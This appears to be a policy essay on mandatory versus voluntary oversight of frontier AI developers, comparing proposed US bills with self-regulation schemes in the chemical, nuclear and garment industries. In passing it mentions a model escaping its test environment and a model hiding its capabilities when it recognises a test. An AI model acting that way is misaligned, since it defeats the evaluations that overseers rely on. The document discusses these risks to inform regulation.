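The most developed American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Large developers would also have to follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain a federally licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time.

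The bill would fill several gaps in the White House accord. Officials would license the verifiers, developers would publish redacted audit reports, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have to report more incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A model that escaped its test environment without causing harm would probably count.

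The power to stop a model is narrower. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

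Other members of Congress have proposed different controls. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of major AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for noncompliance. It applies only to systems offered to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but that version might well not have covered the break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect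 the public.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, which are comfortable majorities but well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. Trump might well veto a strict bill, since the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The rewrite could win Democratic votes but lose the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

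### The case against

Opponents of mandatory rules usually begin by pointing out that lawmaking is slow, and so do some supporters. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside Anthropic's framework, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission, for example, proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

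Some law moves faster, however. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed. Passing a law takes years, but a regulator that already has powers can use them in days. Anthropic received the June export order three days after it launched Fable 5.

Lack of expertise is a more serious objection. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and that the government lacks the model access, methods and technical staff it would need to evaluate frontier models. If Congress overrode state laws before federal testers were ready, there might be no working rules for a while. Rost adds that a model that recognises a test can hide what it can do, so compulsory testing is necessary but not sufficient.

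These problems also apply to hired auditors and ethics boards, and are mostly worse there, because those groups have less access and cannot use classified intelligence. Khan also points out that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for one well-paid government team to examine directly. The need for expertise is a reason to fund that team before giving it a veto.

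National laws also have limited reach abroad. A developer can launch in the United States and delay its European release, and a regulator in Washington cannot easily restrain a foreign rival whose model anyone can download. A large market does give regulators some leverage over foreign companies, and the EU's August requests for information went to Chinese companies as well. Within the United States, the technology industry complains that rules differ from state to state. Broadband Breakfast cites a trade association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Matt Schruers, who heads the association, argues in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. That is a fair complaint about AI law generally, but it has little force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose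 main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

Supporters of regulation should worry most about the objection that governments may misuse the power it gives them. On 10 June, Amodei called for the state to be able to block releases. Two days later, the Commerce Department used its existing powers against Anthropic, citing what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". An official who can withhold approval can also ask for something in return for it, such as better terms for the military or a chatbot that is more favorable to the president.

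Supporters can reasonably argue that, in the United States, declining to pass a safety statute does not protect companies from interference, because the government blocked Anthropic's models without one. A statute could require published reasons, a hearing and court review, none of which Anthropic had on the evening of 12 June. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who cited another national security reason could probably still use export controls.

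The case for mandatory regulation is much weaker in countries without independent courts, where a power to approve models would quickly become a power to censor them. A developer would then need some standard other than local law to decide which conditions to refuse. Companies and human rights groups created the Global Network Initiative (GNI) for that situation.

### One invented release under six regimes

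This case is invented. Calder, an American company with revenue above $5 billion, is ready to release a frontier model in December 2026. In the final tests, the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons fail in 3 of 60 attempts. The engineers need six weeks to fix the problem. Hobart, a rival that has joined no voluntary scheme, will launch a similar model in twelve days.

A GNI-style review would not require anything before the launch. Calder could ask for a confidential exercise with other members and might get good advice, but the subject lies outside GNI's principles on expression and privacy. An assessor would examine the decision years later and judge whether Calder had made a good faith effort, and Calder could cite its 60 tests as evidence.

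A binding board could order a six-week delay only if Calder had given it authority over releases, which Meta has never given the Oversight Board. Calder would also have to refer the matter at once, since the Oversight Board took nearly two weeks to decide its most urgent cases. The order would not bind Hobart, which would launch on time and win customers from Calder. Calder's directors would consider that loss when deciding whether to renew the board's funding.

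The White House accord leaves the matter to a committee of Calder's own directors, once that committee exists. An auditor might report that the controls worked as intended, since the tests did find the fault. The directors must ensure that somebody fixes the fault, but they could launch the model first. Officials might also see the model under the separate August framework and warn Calder against launching it, though Hobart does not have to submit its own model.

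European law binds both companies. If Calder has signed the code of practice, it has promised not to release a model whose risks exceed the company's own criteria, and it must normally give the AI Office its report by launch. The Office could then demand documents, test the model, and order Calder to restrict or withdraw it under threat of a fine. But Calder might launch in America first, and neither the Commission nor anyone else could stop that.

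California would require both companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments at launch. If Calder had promised in its framework to hold back such a model, releasing it would break the law, and Calder could face a $1 million penalty. New York's law would not yet be in force.

An agency with power to block deployments could treat Calder and Hobart alike, but whether it could act in time would depend on its exact powers. Under Anthropic's proposal, it might have to wait until Calder's model was on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, Calder's verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a provisional order before the twelve days were up. The order would last 45 days, slightly longer than the repair would take.

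| Regime | Who decides on the release | When outsiders examine it | On what information | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNI-style review | Calder | Up to three years later | What Calder agrees to show | A plan for improvement and closer attention from members |
| Binding board with power over releases | The board | Within about two weeks at best | What Calder submits | Calder delays, Hobart launches |
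| White House accord | Calder's directors | Whenever the auditor reports | Internal tests and the auditor's report | Directors must see to a repair, with no deadline |
| EU AI Act | Calder, then possibly the Commission | Usually from launch | Calder's report, compelled documents and the Commission's own tests | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal in the EU |
| SB 53 | Calder | From launch | Published reports, and a subpoena if the state investigates | Up to $1 million per violation |
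| Agency with power to block (proposed) | Officials, subject to the courts | Before launch, if the law requires early access | Test results, verifiers' reports and possibly official tests | Neither company may launch until it fixes the fault |

The last row depends on officials being willing to act on three failures in 60 attempts. Calder's lawyers would argue that the information was available elsewhere, that no attack was impending, and that the model's medical benefits outweighed the risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Officials would also need to know whether Hobart's model has the same fault or a worse one, and they would find out only if the law required Hobart's verifier to look for such faults.

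## Whether review without penalties changed conduct in other industries

The Calder example depends on guesses about what companies do when nobody can fine them. Other industries have run voluntary schemes for decades, and researchers have measured what happened to pollution, accidents and working conditions. Their research covers things that voluntary review of AI developers would depend on, such as peer pressure, certification and the honesty of hired auditors. None of the schemes is quite like GNI, though. Chemical and nuclear companies run their own schemes without civil society members, and the best experiment on auditors studied audits required by law.

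### Chemicals: a scheme with no sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably meet by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

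King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution without penalties. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Program members owned about a third of the plants.

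The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers at the start. In one analysis, members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each plant with its own earlier record, membership made no significant difference. King and Lenox therefore did not conclude that the programme made things worse, but they found no evidence that it had helped.

Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member of Responsible Care could truthfully report a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme was probably not the cause. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, because membership made poor performers harder to tell from good ones. They also found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. Responsible Care might have contributed by directing public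 attention to companies outside it.

This work has two important weaknesses. Companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. The estimates of plant output, which researchers need to tell cleaner production from lower production, were also poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

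*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studies Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so the paper tries to separate the programme's effect from that choice by looking at each company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press a company about its plant there, the company has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Members' plants ended up with toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than that of similar plants outside the programme. The method assumes that companies do not transfer cleaner technology between plants. This is doubtful, but such transfers would not obviously make members look worse.

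The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates point to fewer accidents, but they differ too much for the 69% to be reliable.

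The two results may be compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, so a manager who learns at an industry meeting how to prevent one has a strong reason to act. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, so the company has less reason to reduce them. King and Lenox had suggested that sharing good practice works best where the improvement is also profitable. On this reading, voluntary review mainly helps companies do what is already in their interest, and it is least useful where safety costs them money.

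### What outside certification added

The trade association took the criticism seriously and from 2005 required members to hire accredited auditing firms, which inspected their headquarters and plants and certified them every three years. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

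The later evidence is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared program members with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities over the same years.

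Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions paper that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but set no limit on its emissions. A plant could therefore keep its certificate while polluting more than its neighbours, which is probably why certification changed little. GNI's published recommendations were also about systems, so following them may change just as little.

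These findings should be read with caution. American law covered only 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, so by then non-members were doing much of what members did, and there was less difference to detect. Certification of management systems has also had better results elsewhere. Two careful studies found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, cut pollution more than uncertified plants, though another study found no such link.

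Responsible Care did help its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others than before, and that this spillover shrank once the programme existed. Investors apparently thought better of the industry, though the programme's members were not cleaning up faster than other companies. This is a problem for relying on reputation to discipline AI developers, because a scheme that reassures investors and customers without changing conduct removes the pressure that was supposed to make it work.

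The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxides by 45% and nitrogen oxides by 19%, while hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more facilities reported them. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so it does not show whether the programme caused the cuts.

### Nuclear power: the favourite success story

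Defenders of industry self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that operates a commercial reactor has belonged to it since.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities into the plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the teams visit every American reactor roughly every two years, and about 13,000 experts had taken part by the time of the article. The reviewers watch people work and judge performance, whereas a chemical certifier would mostly examine procedures. They give the plant a numerical grade, and the utility's chief executive hears the criticism in person, but the public never sees the reports. Chief executives also learn how their counterparts' plants scored, so a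 poor grade embarrasses them in front of the people whose opinion they value most.

According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can respond to a bad review by taking its concerns to the company's board, pressing for a change of leadership, and applying enough pressure to close a plant for a time. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more power, whereas many trade bodies would have backed down.

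Safety did improve: unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's protection system detects a problem, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a decade later. But nobody has shown how much of this INPO caused, and perhaps nobody can. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was tightening its own rules in the same years. The best-known evidence is *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed case study published in 1994 by the political scientist Joseph Rees, so INPO, though admired, has been tested much less strictly than the chemical industry's weak scheme.

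INPO also had advantages that most voluntary bodies lack, the most important being the threat of action by the NRC. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, after which the NRC inspected and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then told the owner's directors bluntly what it thought of their management. The directors had resisted peer pressure for years, but they gave way when they could not reopen the plant, and the top executives left.

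Insurance gave members a second reason to listen to INPO. Its grades affect a utility's insurance premiums, and the commentator Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of all American reactors also share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, so each utility has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors.

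For INPO's first two decades, most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so they lost no customers by telling another utility how to avoid a valve failure. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it worked on nuclear safety "and nothing else" and was independent of its members and of the regulator, the NRC. That independence is real but incomplete, because the NRC and INPO still write the United States' report on nuclear safety together, most recently the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

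Even with these advantages, INPO could miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the corrosion, which had been developing for years.

Other industries have tried to copy the model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission invited INPO officials to explain how it worked. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that the commission might suggest a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission recommended a safety institute and warned that the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, should not run it, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the Petroleum Institute.

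Like the utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and one company's disaster would hurt them all. But they compete for the same customers, which the utilities did not, and no law makes one pay for another's accident, as one did for the utilities.

### Clothing: what a buyer can make a factory do

Private inspection has its longest record in the clothing trade, where Western brands buy from factories they do not own. In the 1990s, campaigners exposed child labour and abuse at Nike's suppliers, and Nike wrote a code of conduct and began inspecting the suppliers' factories.

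*Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) uses the results of Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Monitoring alone achieved little, despite Nike's considerable spending. Some factories improved substantially, but Locke and other co-authors reported in related work using the same data that almost 80% had stayed the same or got worse. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped factories address the causes of their problems, for example by teaching managers to schedule work so that late orders did not lead to forced overtime.

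Most of these scores came from Nike's own staff, who may have become stricter over time, and the study has no comparison group of uninspected factories. Nike may also have chosen to help the better-run factories, so the study cannot show that Nike's help caused the improvement. Still, the results were unfavorable to Nike, which had a strong incentive to look good in its own data.

Nike could threaten to move its orders elsewhere, so its factory reviews carried a possible penalty, but the threat was weak. A factory selling to six brands could survive losing one, and the buyers who wanted better conditions also wanted lower prices and faster delivery. Distelhorst and Locke later found a small reward for compliance in *Does Compliance Pay?*, which covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries. Purchases from factories that met labour and environmental standards rose by an average of 4% a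 year. Most of this increase came from clothing, the industry that campaigners had targeted for longest.

The Fair Labor Association, which has companies, universities and civil society groups on its board, is the most similar of these schemes to GNI. The labour scholar Mark Anner analysed 805 of its audits from 2002 to 2010. They were much better at detecting problems with pay, hours and safety than at detecting interference with trade unions. Anner argues that this is because companies gain credit for fixing the first kind of problem, while independent unions weaken their control.

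Russell Athletic, an American clothing company and a member of the association, closed a factory in Honduras in early 2009 after its workers had formed a union. The association at first largely accepted Russell's claim that it closed the factory for economic reasons. A rival monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, concluded that hostility to the union had played a large part, and dozens of American universities ended the contracts that let Russell put their names on its clothes. The association then placed Russell under special review, and by the end of the year the company had agreed to open a new factory and rehire the workers. The cancelled contracts probably did more to change Russell's decision than the special review, which is also the strongest measure that GNI's toolkit describes.

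### Bangladesh: a binding agreement and a company-led one

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Commercial auditors had inspected factories in the building for Western buyers, but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. Within three months, brands had created two safety schemes, which covered different garment factories in Bangladesh.

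The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a contract between trade unions and mostly European brands. More than 200 companies eventually signed it. They had to pay for independent inspections, make sure that factories could afford repairs, and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Joining was voluntary, but a signatory that broke its promises could face arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, and both settled. One brand agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at its suppliers.

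About 30 mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, ran the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions were not parties to it, so workers' representatives could not enforce its promises.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions equally, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Companies, with some independent directors |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
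| Who could enforce the companies' promises | Unions, through arbitration and the courts | Other member companies |
| What happened to a factory that refused repairs | All signatories had to stop buying from it | All members had to stop buying from it |
| Share of repairs reported complete | About 85% in 2018, over 90% by 2020 | 93% at its closure in December 2018 |

By these figures, the Alliance did about as well as the Accord, which supporters of binding agreements often present as proof that enforceable promises work. The schemes produced the figures themselves, and labour groups allied with the Accord complained that the Alliance described factories as on track when basic repairs were overdue. Even if the Alliance rated its suppliers somewhat generously, the record does not show that factories repair their buildings only when unions can sue the buyers.

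Both schemes made a large group of buyers leave a dangerous factory at the same time, which Nike alone could not do. The Alliance cut off more than 170 factories. Both also looked for physical faults that a second engineer could check, such as a missing fire door or an overloaded column. Factories that supplied neither group came under a government programme and made repairs far more slowly. These factories were generally smaller and poorer, so the buyers' pressure explains only part of the difference.

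A randomised trial supports the idea that buyers' pressure mattered. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance's companies in 84 factories. In a random selection of them, the Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Part of the law had been largely unenforced until these foreign buyers acted. The selected factories complied with the law more fully and made small gains on measures of safety, without any sign of harm to their business.

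The Accord's legal force probably mattered more for the brands than for the factories. A company that signed could not quietly leave when costs rose or newspapers lost interest. The Alliance's members ended their scheme after five years, while the Accord's signatories negotiated successors, including an international version.

### Forty initiatives at once

Individual cases may have been picked to make a point, but MSI Integrity spent ten years studying the whole field of multi-stakeholder initiatives. It began with a database of how these bodies are governed, how they hold members to account and how outsiders can complain. *The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, describes the database.

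MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives on the scope of their standards, their monitoring methods, their routes for complaint and remedy, and the evidence of their impact on people's rights. To qualify, an initiative needed a governing body drawn from several groups, a transnational standard touching on human rights, and a way to assure the public that members met the standard.

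MSI Integrity found weaknesses at every stage of multi-stakeholder initiatives. Few governing bodies included the workers or communities the standards were meant to protect. Many standards were narrow and missed the causes of abuse, such as the low prices that brands pay. Monitors often used methods unlikely to uncover violations, and victims who complained seldom obtained a remedy. MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. It accepted that the initiatives could be useful for learning and building trust, but said that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

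In August 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a labour standard whose overseers include companies, unions and campaigners. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Bennett Freeman, a former American diplomat and investment executive who had helped to found GNI, replied in "Time to Bury MSIs?—Not so Fast" (Freeman 2020, in *Rethinking MSIs*) that it was premature to declare the initiatives unfit for purpose. He had an obvious stake in the question, but the study's method does not rule out his view. MSI Integrity mostly examined how initiatives were designed and whether anyone had shown that they worked. It did not compare members' conduct with that of similar companies outside the initiatives, as the chemical studies did. Finding little evidence of impact does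 not establish that the impact was small, especially when hardly anyone has paid for a proper evaluation.

The test was also demanding because it measured whether victims get a remedy. A forum that persuades three telephone companies to disclose less in response to police requests has done some good but would fail it. Most of the 40 bodies deal with harm that companies or their suppliers cause, but GNI deals with harm that governments cause through companies, as did the Sullivan Principles for American firms in apartheid South Africa. No complaints procedure could make a government compensate a user it had jailed.

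Even so, the study shifts the burden of proof to the initiatives' supporters. After two decades and dozens of initiatives, they ought to be able to point to several that measurably protected people. Some critics conclude that promises must be enforceable, as brands' promises were under the Accord. According to MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs*, the debate that followed the report opened with Christie Miedema's essay "Binding Brands to Create Change".

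### Who pays the reviewer

In most of these schemes, including GNI and the White House accord on AI, companies choose and pay the reviewer. Economists have long suspected that this corrupts the results. The best test is an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

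From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those that filed false reports. But plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them.

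The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, when other plants reported paying an average of about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
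- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched these checks earned more than those whose figures did not.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the legal limit. Many of these readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract no attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the problem, rather than a few dishonest firms.

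A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest fall compared with the wide differences between plants. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest punishments. The regulator reserved these, including closure and disconnection of electricity, for plants far above the limit.

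The trial introduced four changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but an assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the inspection unless someone checks the work. Without checks, higher pay might only raise auditors' profits. Anthropic's proposal to assign AI auditors at random would adopt one of the four changes, and the White House accord includes none of them.

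The trial also took place within a compulsory system. If Gujarat had had no regulator, honest reports would only have given the plants' owners information they already had. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that independent payment makes reviews more truthful, and that truthful reviews change conduct when somebody with power acts on them.

### What separated the schemes that worked

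| Scheme | What reviewers examined | Who could impose a serious cost | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | Companies' own self-assessments | Nobody | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, certified from 2005 | Management systems | The association, which had never expelled anyone for non-compliance when certification began | None detected |
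| INPO | Plant operations | The NRC, insurers | Safety improved, but with no comparison group |
| Nike's audits | Working conditions | One buyer among several | Limited |
| Accord and Alliance | Fire, electrical and structural faults | Many buyers together, and courts for the Accord's brands | Most repairs completed |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Measured emissions | The state regulator | Honest reports and less pollution |

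In every case of clear improvement, someone outside the review could impose consequences for a bad result. This was not always a government. Clothing brands acting together closed off a factory's market, and universities did much the same to Russell Athletic. These cases therefore show that review without penalties can change conduct when others impose consequences, but they don't show that it can do so otherwise. Embarrassment among colleagues was seldom enough. Studies of self-policing American companies also find that they keep their promises better where government inspectors are active.

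For review to change conduct, its consequences have to fall on companies that cannot easily go elsewhere. All American reactor operators belong to INPO, and a garment factory that lost the Accord's 200 brands as customers had few comparable buyers left. A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep selling chemicals. GNI is closer to Responsible Care, because its members can resign without losing a licence, an insurer or a major customer.

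Reviewers in the better schemes examined the danger itself, and a second person could check their findings. A second engineer can check whether a column bears its load, for example, or measure a chimney's emissions again. Certifying that a company had a process for reducing pollution did not reduce pollution. An AI model's safeguards are easier to review this way than a company's decision to accept a government's terms. Two teams can attack the safeguards independently, but a reviewer of the decision has to judge what a better negotiator might have obtained.

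Independence from the reviewed company helps a great deal but is not enough. Responsible Care's outside certifiers had no detectable effect, while the Alliance's companies ran their own scheme and got buildings repaired. The Gujarat results suggest that independence matters most where false reports are profitable and hard to spot, and that someone should re-test the reviewers' work as well as the companies'. The question of independence also arises over who funds the evaluators that AI developers use.

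Reviews also worked better when companies could afford to act on them or gained by doing so. The Accord made brands responsible for ensuring that repairs were affordable, Nike's suppliers improved when they learned to organise work better, and chemical companies seem to have been more willing to prevent explosions than emissions. No scheme has offered to share the cost a frontier developer bears when it delays a model for six weeks.

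These conditions come from a handful of cases and tend to occur together, so nobody knows how well a scheme with only two or three of them would work. INPO had nearly all of them and still took most of a decade to gain authority over its members.

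## Whether voluntary commitments hold when national laws conflict

The reviewers who changed conduct in other industries had powerful backers, such as a regulator or a large group of buyers. When a technology company resists a government demand, the most powerful party wants it to break its commitment. But governments often ask for more than their own laws allow, or cite no law at all, which gives companies some room to resist.

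### What a company can do

A company can start by asking the government to put its demand in writing and name the law behind it. The Global Network Initiative notes in its policy brief that officials also use informal, less transparent pressure, often called jawboning. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models. Lawyers doubted that any law supported this, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. An assessor can check afterwards whether a company asked for the legal basis. A local manager can also cite that check as the reason for asking, which is safer than telling a police officer that they doubt the demand.

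The company can then read the order narrowly. If a warrant covers one week of a user's chats, the company should send only that week. Routine review is probably most valuable for such requests. Users rarely learn about them, so a reviewer may be the only outsider who compares what the police asked for with what the company sent.

Going to court is slower and more public. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft, a GNI member, with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data held abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress changed the law so that such orders cover an American company's data wherever it is stored. Reviewers add little to a legal argument, but they can ask a company why it didn't challenge an order in court. Where judges answer to the government, a lawsuit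 may achieve nothing and endanger the company's staff.

A company can also limit the data available for a government to demand. When Google opened a censored Chinese search site in 2006, it kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country so that police there could not seize users' messages. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users, which preserved that protection for users elsewhere but left British users less secure. Reviewers can help most with these choices before launch, when a product is easier to change.

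Publishing a government's demand warns users and may embarrass the government. Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company and GNI member, used to publish the orders it received in Myanmar, but stopped about two weeks after the military coup of February 2021. A company that cannot publish an order may be able to describe it to reviewers in confidence, but secrecy laws sometimes forbid this too.

Finally, the company can leave the country. Telenor sold its Myanmar business in 2022, saying that the authorities wanted it to switch on interception equipment and that doing so would breach European sanctions. The buyers included a local company with reported ties to the military, and they acquired the records of about 18 million customers. Reviewers could have asked Telenor what would happen to those records, but they could not have found it a better buyer.

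### The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

The Sullivan Principles are the longest test of a voluntary code that conflicted with national law. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Philadelphia minister and director of General Motors, persuaded twelve American companies to sign a code on how they treated workers in South Africa. According to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985), signatories pledged equal pay and integrated facilities, as well as special housing, education and training for their South African employees. South African law still required segregation in many workplaces, so a company that kept its pledge could break the law. The government mostly let the companies follow the code and relaxed several of the rules over the following years.

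The consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated the signatories every year, using questionnaires that the companies filled in. It described the top group as "making good progress", the next as "making progress", and the lowest as needing "to become more active". Sullivan could not fine anyone, but some American universities and public pension funds used the ratings to decide which shares to keep.

Many companies avoided the ratings by not signing the Sullivan Principles. Schmidt's *One Step--in the Wrong Direction* reported that 144 of about 350 American companies in South Africa had signed by October 1981. The ratings mainly covered things managers controlled, such as canteens, wages and training. In the mid-1980s Sullivan asked companies to challenge the apartheid laws directly, but companies could not give their workers the vote.

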